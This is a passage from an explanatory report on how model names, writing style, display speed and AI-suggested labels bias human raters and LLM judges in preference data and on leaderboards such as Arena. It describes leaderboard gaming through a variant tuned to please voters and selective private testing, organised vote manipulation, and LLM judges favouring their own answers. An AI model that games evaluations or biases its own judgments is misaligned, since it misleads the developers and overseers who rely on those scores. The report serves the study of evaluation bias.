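GPT-5 scored the quality of each person's finished picture, message and phrases. These rose in quality with the capability of the model the person had actually used, but the description made no significant difference to the scores. People's performance did not predict how much their opinion of the model changed. Their opinion depended instead on whether the model had met their expectations and whether they felt more capable when working with it.

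This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Each combination of real and described model had only nine participants. Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p values for running several tests. Correcting for two measures would lower the significance threshold to 0.025. The difference in intelligence ratings (p = 0.0009) would still be significant, but the difference in usefulness (p = 0.029) would narrowly miss the threshold. GPT-5's quality scores agreed only loosely with those of human raters, though about as well as the human raters agreed with each other. The participants were also users giving an overall impression after a long session. A paid rater who compares two finished answers has both texts in front of her and may rely less on reputation.

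The study is a closer match for public leaderboards, where visitors write their own prompts. On the third task, when the model had been oversold, people sent more and shorter messages, and their final phrases were nearly twice as similar to the model's wording. People treated the model more like a collaborator when it had been undersold. Knowing which model they were talking to could therefore change visitors' conversations as well as their votes.

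### What a name adds to the scores

Suppose a company shows raters the models' names, and model A's reputation adds a constant b to its score in every comparison with a less famous model. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A + b − s_B)))

Fitting the usual formula to these votes gives s_A + b as the estimate of A's score. More votes make that estimate more precise but no closer to s_A, because nothing in the votes separates the effect of A's reputation from the effect of its text. If b were 0.30, the same as the shift from Haverals and Martin's labels, A would gain 52 Elo points with no improvement in its text.

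A reward model usually receives only the text, so if raters favour model A because of its name, the reward model will learn to give higher scores to whatever distinguishes A's writing, such as its layout or the phrases it often uses. The company would then train its own chatbot to imitate those features.

When both responses in a preference pair come from the same model, knowing the model's name can't bias the rater toward either one, which removes much of this problem. The name could still make the rater check both less carefully, as the human label did for fallacies. It would also matter if the rater scored each response on a scale instead of choosing between them.

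The direction of the bias is hard to predict. A famous name raises expectations, and people in Morabito's study lowered their opinion of a model that fell short of their expectations. A rater might forgive a famous model's small mistake or penalize it more harshly. The halo effect was stronger than the disappointment in that study, but a company can't correct for the bias simply by subtracting 52 points from the best-known model's score.

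### The case for telling raters

The best argument for disclosure is that a source's record is evidence. A rater with no medical training who reads two answers about a painkiller can't tell which dose is right, and she could reasonably trust the model that usually gets doses right.

Suppose model X answers such questions correctly 95% of the time and model Y 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree about a dose, and exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is X is:

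(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.83

A rater who can't check the dose would be right half the time if she guessed, and 83% of the time if she knew the models' names and chose X. A user in the same position should want to know the names.

The company that collects her label, however, can look up the models' records itself. Her vote for X would repeat what the company already knew and add nothing about this answer. If the company combined the vote with the record, it would count the same evidence twice, as it does with a copied label.

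It would also make reputations hard to change. Suppose Y's developer fixes the dosing errors in the next version. Raters who can't check doses would keep choosing X, and the company would conclude that Y hadn't improved. A rater who can't judge a claim needs a way to check it, such as the drug's official label, or the option to pass the item to a pharmacist.

Another argument for naming the model concerns conflicts of interest. Tomkins and colleagues report that the American Economic Association announced in 2011 that it would end double-blind review because anonymity was hard to maintain and gave reviewers less information, for example about authors' possible conflicts of interest. A rater may likewise work for one developer or own its shares. But the company can ask about that when it hires her and keep her away from the relevant comparisons, without naming the model on any item.

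Raters sometimes need facts about the model to judge a reply. If a user asks "Which company made you?", the rater needs the correct answer to mark the reply. She may also need to know whether the model could search the web before marking down a claim that it looked something up. The company can supply such facts for the items that need them and leave the model's name off everything else.

### Quality of a response and satisfaction with a product

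The remaining argument for telling raters is that real users know which product they are using. If people enjoy a story less when they think it took six minutes to write, that loss of enjoyment is real, and a company that runs only blind tests will misjudge how its customers feel.

That is a good reason to show the name when the question is about customers. The quality of a response is how well the text serves the person who asked, whoever wrote it. Satisfaction with a product also depends on its name, its price and what people have heard about it. Morabito's participants showed a similar difference, since the description they had read influenced their opinion of the model but not the quality of their work.

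People's ratings of a conversation can also be a poor guide to how much it changed their views. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 people talked to one of six AI models, most of them about a policy question. They gave the models clearly different ratings for accuracy, persuasiveness and enjoyment, but the models' effects on their views did not differ significantly overall.

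A company training a chatbot needs labels that measure the quality of its responses. A label that partly reflects the chatbot's reputation rewards something training can't improve. A leaderboard meant to help people choose a model should also measure quality rather than reputation, because readers already know which models are famous and consult the ranking to find out whether the fame is deserved.

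For a launch decision or a forecast of how many customers will stay, the company should ask about satisfaction and show the name, price and everything else a customer would see. Morabito and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what they expect, so that analysts can account for those expectations. This would also help to explain whether satisfaction fell because the answers got worse or because the advertising promised too much.

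The WSDM trial suggests that getting both measurements from the same people, by revealing the name after they have rated the text, would understate the name's effect. Once the reviewers had submitted their scores, the organizers showed everyone the authors' names and let them discuss the papers. Reviewers who had been blind changed 41 scores and those who had known the names all along changed 32, a difference that chance could explain. The formerly blind reviewers also moved no further towards the other reviewers' scores. People who have committed to a judgment seem reluctant to revise it because of a name, which protects a locked first rating but makes it a poor baseline for measuring the name's effect.

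It is better to use two groups. The company would randomly assign raters to see the same pairs of responses with or without the models' names, and ask which response they prefer. This doesn't require lying to raters, which Haverals and Martin did by swapping labels. If the name has an effect of 0.30 on the Bradley–Terry scale for evenly matched pairs, the company needs about 700 labels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At $3 a label, both groups would cost roughly $4,200. Suppose 57% of the blind group and 65% of the other group prefer the company's own model. The text then accounts for a lead of 0.28, or 49 Elo points, and the name adds 0.34, or 59 points.

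## How to keep the model unrecognisable and check that raters were blind

A rater may recognise a model's writing even when its name is hidden, and the model's reputation can then sway her much as seeing the name would.

### How Arena hides the models

In a battle on Arena, the largest public voting site for AI models, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, both names appear after the vote, and the site then draws new models for the next prompt. Visitors can also choose two models by name to compare. Arena keeps those votes for research but leaves them out of the rankings, along with any vote cast after the names appear.

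Showing a visitor the models' names only after she votes keeps the names from influencing that vote. She also learns what each model's writing looks like, so she is less blind in later battles. Seeing the names is probably one reason volunteers take part, but a company that pays its raters can withhold the names until the project ends.

Visitors may favour a familiar company even when a battle shows no names. In May 2026, Arena began counting battles it had inserted into ordinary chats, where the visitor had been talking to a model she had chosen. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage in these battles. Visitors may have recognised a style they already liked, or the answers may have fitted better with the conversation so far. Arena now removes the average effect, whatever its cause, by including a term for it in its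 Bradley–Terry formula.

Companies also use Arena to test unreleased models. Under the policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena gives each of these models its own codename and sends the results privately to the developer. The codename hides the developer, but it stays the same from battle to battle. A visitor who sees the same codename after three excellent answers may remember it, discuss it with other users and start looking for the model's style.

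Nicknames can catch on. In August 2025, Arena listed a new Google image model under the nickname "nano-banana". A week later, Arena reported that the model had brought in so much traffic that people were requesting images in a part of the site that couldn't produce them. The nickname was still part of Google's model names in October 2026.

A fixed label does more harm if raters can see it while they judge. If a company calls one model "Model K" throughout a project, a rater who has read ten good answers from Model K will expect the eleventh to be good too. Assigning the labels "Response 1" and "Response 2" at random for each pair avoids this, because neither label stays with one model.

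### How identity leaks without a name

The most obvious leak is a model naming itself or its developer. When asked who they were, models did this more than 90% of the time in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). Arena uses a language model to find and discard conversations in which a visitor tried to learn a model's identity. Such conversations accounted for less than 4% of votes in July 2025.

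Ordinary answers also contain clues about which model wrote them. The same researchers trained simple classifiers to tell one target model's answers from those of other models, using only how often each word appeared. Guessing would have been right half the time. The classifiers were right 92–96% of the time on ordinary English prompts, and more than 95% of the time for most models on well-chosen prompts. Classifiers that used only the number of words in an answer were right 67–78% of the time.

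Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots from 2024 had written a response (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025). It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers replaced every word with "xxx" but kept the headings, bold type, lists and other formatting, a classifier was still right 73.1% of the time. ChatGPT often used words such as "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use phrases such as "according to the text".

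By late 2026, the strongest AI models could recognise a model's writing without being specially trained to. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it, without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The clues given in the explanations included Claude's dry wit and quiet endings, GPT's hedged claims and aphorisms, and Gemini's strings of adjectives and mixture of curly and straight quotation marks.

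Opus 5.5 did much worse at naming the exact version, and never correctly named it for any of the 24 models released in 2026. If raters are similar, they will recognise a company's style before they can tell its models apart, and will judge a new model by the reputation of older ones.

Refusals may also reveal which model a rater is judging, because companies set different limits on what their models will do and the models decline in different stock phrases. Hiding this clue would also hide something the rater is supposed to judge.

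All these accuracy figures come from software, and people are probably much worse at the task. The closest comparison is a test with human authors in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), where people who saw only a paper's title and abstract picked out its author 11% of the time, while an AI model did so 42% of the time. Paid raters may do better than those people because they read hundreds of answers from a handful of models.

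A wrong guess about which model wrote a text can also bias a vote. Desai and colleagues found that the three best detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's model Kimi K3 to Claude. A rater who made the same mistake would judge Kimi K3 by Claude's reputation.

On a public site, people who can recognise a model can vote for or against it regardless of the answers. Simulations in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* indicated that organised voting could change a model's rank if the site had no defences. Arena said at the time that it knew of no such attempt. It already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and more bot tests. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. A company with a known group of paid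 raters faces less risk of this kind of manipulation.

### Speed and the way text appears

In a live chat, a long pause can identify a model that reasons before it answers. Speed can also affect a vote even if the rater doesn't know which model it is. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper by the designers of the French government's voting site, lists speed as a possible source of bias and suggests that faster answers may seem more fluent or reliable.

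Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found the opposite on that site when an answer appeared all at once. From March 2026, if a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly either generated a new answer or replayed an old one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, while replayed answers appeared in full within a fraction of a second.

The researchers found 265 texts that the site had shown both gradually and all at once. Leaving out ties, these texts won on average 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Visitors also rated them less complete and called them incorrect more often when they appeared at once. If those averages came from a single matchup, the difference would equal about 205 Elo points, four times the effect of the authorship labels in Haverals and Martin's experiment.

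The cause is unclear. People may think less work went into an instant answer, or they may find it easier to read text as it unfolds. The site replayed answers only to repeated prompts, which tend to be short, so the effect may differ for longer and harder questions. Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones did not win detectably more or less often, so it matters most that both answers appear in the same way.

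Some sites hold back the faster answer so that both appear together. *BigCodeArena* (2025), which compares models on programming tasks, shows the results only when both programs have finished running. *Copilot Arena* (2025), which offers programmers two suggestions for completing their code, also waits until both are ready.

Equalising delays makes raters wait longer. Copilot Arena's users were less likely to accept either suggestion as the delay grew, so its designers changed how they paired models and cut the delay by a third. On the French site, Chen and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the wait for the first answers reduced the share of visitors who asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. For ordinary preference pairs, a company can avoid the problem by generating both responses before the rater opens the task. It needs to equalise delays only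 when raters chat with the models directly.

### What it costs to disguise the text

A company can hide names that identify the model by discarding any conversation that contains one, as Arena does, or by replacing each name with a neutral placeholder. Discarding is safer, but the company then needs a separate test of how the model answers questions about itself.

Randomising which response appears on the left takes almost no effort. It stops raters from learning that one model is always on the left, and it prevents a preference for one side from favouring one model, though it doesn't disguise the models' writing. Suppose two models are equally good and raters choose the left-hand response 55% of the time. If model A is always on the left, it gains a false lead of 35 Elo points. If the sides are random, each model wins half the time. Arena found a bias towards the left in the battles it inserted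 into chats, and corrected the scores for it.

Changing the text itself takes more work and does surprisingly little to hide which model wrote it. Sun and colleagues tested several changes on text from four smaller models, so random guessing would identify the right model 25% of the time.

| Change to the responses | How often a classifier identified the model |
|---|---|
| None | 96.3% |
| Models told to use plain text | 91.4% |
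| Models told to write one paragraph of at most 100 words | 93.0% |
| Another model paraphrased the responses | 92.2% |
| Another model translated them into Chinese | 92.7% |
| Another model summarised them | 57.5% |

The researchers trained a new classifier for each change, so these figures show how much identifying information remained in the text. A rater who knows only a model's usual style might not recognise it after a paraphrase. Plain text may also hide a model better from people than from software, since people notice bold headings more easily than small differences in word frequency.

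But formatting is sometimes part of a good answer. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a table can make doses easier to compare. If users will see the formatting, a company that strips it out has raters judging something different from what users will get. A milder rule is to display both responses in the same font, with the same heading sizes and style of quotation marks, and keep their lists and tables.

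Paraphrasing changes more of what the rater judges. A paraphrase of the painkiller answer might turn "ask a pharmacist about the alcohol" into "consider seeking advice", and the pharmacist would mark down a weakness that the original didn't have. It could also make a confusing answer clearer. If the company attaches these ratings to the original responses, its reward model will learn from text the raters never read. Paraphrasing makes more sense when the question is only whether an argument or a set of facts is right, but someone still has to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

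### Adjusting the scores for style

A company can instead leave the responses as they are and account for style when it calculates the scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how Arena does this, using the site's former name. They add style terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only one, it becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γz)))

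z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of the two lengths)

The number γ measures how much voters favour longer answers. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so 20 extra words count for much more in a short answer than in a long one. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold type and lists.

Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41. A's answers are typically 600 words long and B's are 400, so z is 0.2. If γ is 1.5, length accounts for 0.30 of the gap, leaving 0.11. The formula predicts that A would win about 53% of the time if the answers were equally long.

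The regression estimates γ and the models' scores together from all the battles. It can separate them because answer lengths vary. If A does better against B when A's answer is unusually long, that is evidence for a length effect. If A's answers were always longer than B's by the same proportion, we could not tell from their battles alone whether A won because of length or quality.

Li and colleagues applied this method and found that length mattered far more than the formatting terms. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two smaller models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

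The method's main weakness is that answer lengths are not randomised. An answer may be longer because it works through a problem step by step, which also makes it more likely to be correct. Adjusting for length in the regression can then discount votes that the answer earned through better reasoning, which lowers the model's score for being thorough. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials. A company could run one by asking the same model for short and long versions of an answer and having raters check that the content is equally good.

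Style can also affect votes more on some tasks than on others. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently on answers based on web searches, and temporarily returned to the ordinary formula for its search leaderboard.

Style control does not make raters blind. They may still recognise a model by its dry wit and vote for it because they admire the company. The regression used for style control has no term for wit, so it would not remove the benefit of the company's reputation from the model's score.

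### When blind voters reward a crowd-pleasing style

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena. The announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, credited the score to an "experimental chat version". That version had reached second place, according to Techedt (2025), but developers could download only a different one. Meta's website described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality".

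Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. That version ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which also noted that score differences between models were often marginal. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the listed name included "Experimental".

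The votes were blind, so Meta's name can't explain the high rank. Voters chose the answer they preferred, and Meta had tuned a model to produce answers that people prefer. Charm, length and enthusiasm can still influence blind raters. A company that wants to know which answer is more accurate has to ask raters that question and give them the means to check.

A second criticism was that companies could inflate their scores by testing many variants privately and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which identified 27 unreleased variants that Meta had tested on Arena before the launch. If 27 variants are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 5 Elo points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average, by chance alone.

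In its reply, Arena estimated the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would fade as new votes came in. Arena now marks such scores as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. New votes correct for luck but not for a crowd-pleasing style, because new voters will like it too. They also don't measure the public product if the company tested a different version. Arena therefore requires developers of models listed just before release to confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical.

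### Asking raters to guess

Since no remedy hides a model completely, a company should check whether its raters can recognise it. After a rater has recorded her choice, the screen can ask which of the two responses came from model X, with "left", "right" and "don't know" as the options. Bang's blinding index, a measure from clinical trials, summarises the replies:

blinding index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all replies

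If 60 of 100 replies are right, 20 are wrong and 20 are "don't know", the index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. It would be 1 if everyone guessed correctly, 0 if right and wrong guesses were equally common, and −1 if everyone guessed wrongly. The company would get an index of 0.4 if 40 raters recognised the model, 40 guessed at random and got half right, and 20 said they didn't know. With 100 independent replies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.56.

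Asking a rater to guess which model wrote a response can spoil the blinding, because she may start looking for clues in later items. So the company should ask at the end of a session, about a few of the pairs she has just judged, and shouldn't tell her whether she was right.

The index can be high even when the writing didn't give the model away. Suppose model X is better, and raters prefer its response in 70% of pairs. They can't recognise its style, but they have heard that it is the best model available, so they always guess that the response they preferred came from X. They will be right 70% of the time and wrong 30%, which also gives an index of 0.4. Here the raters based their guesses on the quality of the responses, and their beliefs about X didn't affect their votes.

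The company can separate the two explanations by looking only at pairs in which the rater preferred the other model's response. Raters who always credit X with the better response will be wrong every time, giving an index of −1. Raters who recognise X's writing will often still name it correctly, giving an index above 0. Real raters will probably do some of both, so it helps to ask why they chose the model they did. "It was more accurate" suggests that the rater guessed from quality, while "it always ends with a question" suggests that the rater knows the model's habits.

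An index near 0 can be misleading. It could mean that none of the raters could tell which model they were rating, or that half were confidently right and half confidently wrong. The company should also report how many raters answered "don't know", and calculate the index separately for each pair of models.

Raters who recognise a model may still vote as they would have otherwise. To find out, the company can run the two-group trial described earlier, but recognition in the unnamed group will shrink the difference between the groups. If 40% of that group recognise the model and react as they would to its name, the measured difference will be only about 60% of the name's full effect. A measured effect of 0.30 on the Bradley–Terry scale would then imply a full effect of roughly 0.50.

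## Whether to show raters an AI system's verdict

An AI system can rate most answers before a person opens them, so a company has to decide whether to show its raters that rating. Showing it could save time, since confirming a label should take less work than choosing one. *DALL* (2026), which describes a data-labelling system, notes that people increasingly validate or correct labels from language models instead of producing every label themselves. Showing the rating could also help with judgments that are too hard for people to make unaided. For such judgments, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes showing raters AI-written critiques, but warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

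Survey researchers have long faced the same choice when they check how clerks sort written answers, such as job descriptions, into categories. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first clerk's category and decides whether it is right. In independent verification, the checker sorts the answer without seeing that category, and someone then compares the two categories.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to label 100 answers about painkillers "safe" or "unsafe", and the system gets 20 wrong. A pharmacist who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the system's, labels them all without seeing its verdicts. She will disagree with 16 of the 20 wrong labels and 16 of the 80 right ones, so the company has 32 disagreements to settle and four errors go undetected. If she instead sees the verdicts and accepts half of the wrong ones, ten errors go undetected. But she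 will probably also challenge fewer correct labels, which leaves the company fewer disagreements to settle.

Some projects save more work by showing people only what an AI judge has flagged. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing AI judges, people reviewed the judges' criticisms of AI agents' work, but only for tasks where a judge had flagged at least one error. The researchers acknowledge that this favours precision (the share of flagged errors that are real) over recall (the share of real errors that get flagged).

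### How suggestions move the labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested AI suggestions on a task with no single correct answer. Its 410 raters read quotes from community conversations and chose the themes that applied, producing over 7,000 annotations. The main set was 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about Covid and vaccination, with 20 possible themes. Five people labelled each quote. Some raters worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as a line of text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or as highlighted options on the form.

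Raters took 66 to 79 seconds per quote with the suggestions and 54 seconds without them, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were. Raters who saw suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those who didn't.

When raters worked alone, the majority chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested. When they saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. If raters accept a share c of the suggestions without judging them, and otherwise choose as they would have alone, then:

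share of suggestions chosen = c + (1 − c) × share chosen without seeing them

Solving for c gives 0.68 to 0.78, as if the majority had accepted roughly 70% or more of the suggestions without question. That may overstate the copying, because a person choosing from 20 themes can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may have reminded her of a theme she would agree with. Nobody has a correct set of labels to separate useful reminders from uncritical acceptance.

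Showing raters GPT-4's suggestions raised its measured performance, even though its output stayed the same. GPT-4 produced one list of themes for each quote. Schroeder and colleagues first scored these lists against the majority choices of people who had worked alone, and GPT-4 got an average F1 score of 0.47. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model adds themes that people reject or misses themes that they choose. Other raters then saw GPT-4's lists and accepted most of what was on them, so their majority choices formed a new answer key that contained many of GPT-4's own suggestions. Against this key, the same lists scored 0.79. The score for Meta's Llama rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

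If a company trained its next model on the new key and used that model to suggest labels, the next raters would start from suggestions that reflected GPT-4's tendencies. Checks on agreement between raters would not reveal this, because highlighting the suggestions also raised agreement. The five raters unanimously chose only 8% of GPT-4's suggestions when they worked alone, but 38% when the form highlighted them in advance.

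Suggestions can also change the conclusions people draw from the labels. Unaided raters identified data as a basis for people's vaccine decisions in four of the 200 quotes. With GPT-4's text suggestions, the count rose to 19, and this motive went from the rarest on the list to one of the more common. A health department that relied on the second count could plan a different campaign.

To measure a model's performance, a company therefore needs some labels from people who saw no AI suggestions. Using suggestions from a model other than the one being tested only partly solves the problem. Llama scored 0.62 when the researchers used GPT-4's labels as the answer key, but 0.44 when they used the unaided human labels, so an answer key influenced by one model would probably still inflate the other's score.

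### Which errors people catch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task with a correct answer. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Participants saw a table alongside a figure for a particular year and type of emission, presented as an AI's suggestion, and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, which let them control which ones were wrong.

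Each person checked ten figures. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. The researchers scored only the remaining seven, of which four were wrong. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Half of the participants could also win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

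Having to type a correction made people reject fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy barely changed, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. Neither the quality of the first three suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference, although the bonus was small and went to so few people that it may not have motivated anyone.

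People's existing opinion of AI was more clearly associated with their performance. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI, and those who viewed it more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. Still, the result suggests that a company whose raters all like AI should be especially careful about showing them an AI's verdicts.

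People also caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the task's rules to detect. A pharmacist might notice that an AI verdict misquotes the dose on the packet, but accept one that misapplies the company's policy on alcohol.

Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so the results don't show how well people would have done alone. The suggestions were also wrong much more often than a good AI system's would be. People who see a hundred correct verdicts before the first mistake may be less alert than these participants.

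Raters in an earlier study were more resistant to bad suggestions. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, had 21 students sort tweets about pandemic measures into four categories, such as support and opposition. On 60 tweets that experts had already labelled, students who saw suggestions from a model trained on the experts' labels were right 91% of the time, compared with 71% for students who saw no suggestions.

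That gain is weak evidence that students could spot mistakes, because the suggestions on those tweets matched the experts' labels 97% of the time. A student who accepted every one would have beaten the group's average. The students' corrections are better evidence. They rejected more than a quarter of the suggestions overall, and the acceptance rate hardly changed between the first round (73%) and the second (72%), so they did not become more trusting with practice. In 99 cases they changed "comment" to "unrelated", typically where the model had based its label on a word such as "measures" in a tweet about something else.

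Such mistakes are obvious to anyone who reads the tweet. GPT-4's suggested themes were harder to reject because many were at least plausible. Together, these studies suggest that people correct an AI system when they can see that it is wrong, but tend to follow it on borderline cases, where a company most needs a separate human opinion. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a review of data labelling in education, also cites evidence that incorrect labels from a language model can make people less accurate.

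### When raters need the help

Hiding AI help altogether makes less sense when people do the task badly without it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people who could search the web judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were factually accurate. The average person was right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. An AI rater that searched the web and weighed the evidence was right 87.7% of the time.

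The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI rater was right only 60.5% of the time, and the majority of unaided people 71.3%. The researchers therefore used the AI's verdict on the other sentences and the people's verdict on these 280. The gain over the AI alone is the share of sentences that go to people, multiplied by how much better people do on them:

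280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

Using both human and AI verdicts raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, although no person saw an AI verdict. It worked because people and the AI tended to make different mistakes. Their mistakes would have overlapped more if the people had seen the AI's verdicts first.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences, each with a separate group of raters. Only one method made raters significantly more accurate than unaided raters. It showed them the search results and short quotations that the AI had selected, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw the evidence did about as well as unaided raters (64.0% against 61.5%).

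People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 84–86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing the AI's confidence as well did not solve the problem. Neither did showing two AI-written cases for opposite verdicts, which left accuracy about the same as without help, perhaps because raters had so much to read that they ignored the cases. As in discussions between raters, people can check evidence but mostly just follow a verdict.

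When the researchers collected enough ratings to take a majority vote with the evidence on screen, accuracy reached 84.5% on the 280 sentences and 91.3% overall. Some of that gain may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate it.

With practice, unaided raters' average accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7% by a third round. At that point, seeing the evidence no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. A company that introduces AI help for new raters should therefore keep testing it against unaided rating as they gain experience. It also has to update the comparison as AI raters improve, since people may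 outperform them on fewer items.

### AI judges as members of the panel

A company can treat an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a person, as another rater and combine its label with the others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes this as an alternative to showing people the AI's output. *Modernizing Ground Truth* mentions a test for whether a model is good enough to replace a human rater, which compares the model with at least three people on 50 to 100 items.

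Adding a second copy of the same model achieves little. In *CARGO* (2026), two copies of one model checked 40 items from a benchmark of AI agents' work, using different instructions and without seeing each other's labels. Only one item produced a disagreement that needed settling. Yet the copies detected just three of the ten cases where the researchers had corrupted the procedure, for example by deleting a step, and both missed the same deleted steps. Kohli's estimate that nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent ones suggests that even different models' judgments overlap heavily.

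Names that are irrelevant to quality can influence an LLM judge much as they influence people. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adding a line saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted an LLM's assessments by 12–13 percentage points. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave LLM judges two summaries by the same LLM but labelled one as the work of an older kind of machine learning system. Depending on the judge, the labels shifted 29–51% of the probability towards the verdict they favoured.

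LLM judges may also be biased toward their own writing, which most human raters are not asked to judge. Three studies seem to disagree about whether this self-preference exists and whether hiding model names prevents it.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a blog post for each of ten titles. All three models then judged the posts with no model names attached, with the true names, and with two different sets of false names.

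Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the task by having ten models choose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored one another's sets for qualities such as originality. In a second experiment, the researchers told each judge, sometimes falsely, that a set was its "own selection" or the work of "another language model", without naming any model.

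In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question. For 200 of the questions, the models ranked the answers again, with each answer labelled with the true name of the model that wrote it.

| Study | Self-preference without labels | Effect of labels |
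|---|---|---|
| Saraf and colleagues | Each model gave its own posts 45–50% of its votes, where an even split would be 33% | Up to 50 points in votes for the best post, and up to 12 in quality ratings |
| Chae and colleagues | None after controlling for quality and for how strict each judge was | "Own" sets scored 0.43 points higher than "other" sets on a seven-point scale |
| Ansari and colleagues | Judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did | Self-preference fell by 0.09 places, or about 8% |

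### Why the three studies differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study measured. Saraf and colleagues tracked how votes changed when a post carried a different model's name, which includes the effect of that model's reputation. Ansari and colleagues instead calculated, for each answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

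A lower rank is better, so a positive number means the model favoured its own answer. If seeing Claude's name made all eight judges move Claude's answer up two places, both terms would fall by two and the difference would stay the same. A name could therefore change the whole ranking without changing this measure, so the 8% figure doesn't show that names are harmless.

Gemini's results in the 2025 study show how much the two measures can differ. Without names, Gemini gave its own posts 45% of its votes, while the other two models gave them 7–12%. With true names, Gemini gave them 11%, and the other models about 1% or less. The name sharply lowered Gemini's scores, but the gap between its own votes and the others' narrowed from roughly 36 points to 11. By a measure like that of Ansari and colleagues, revealing the names reduced self-preference.

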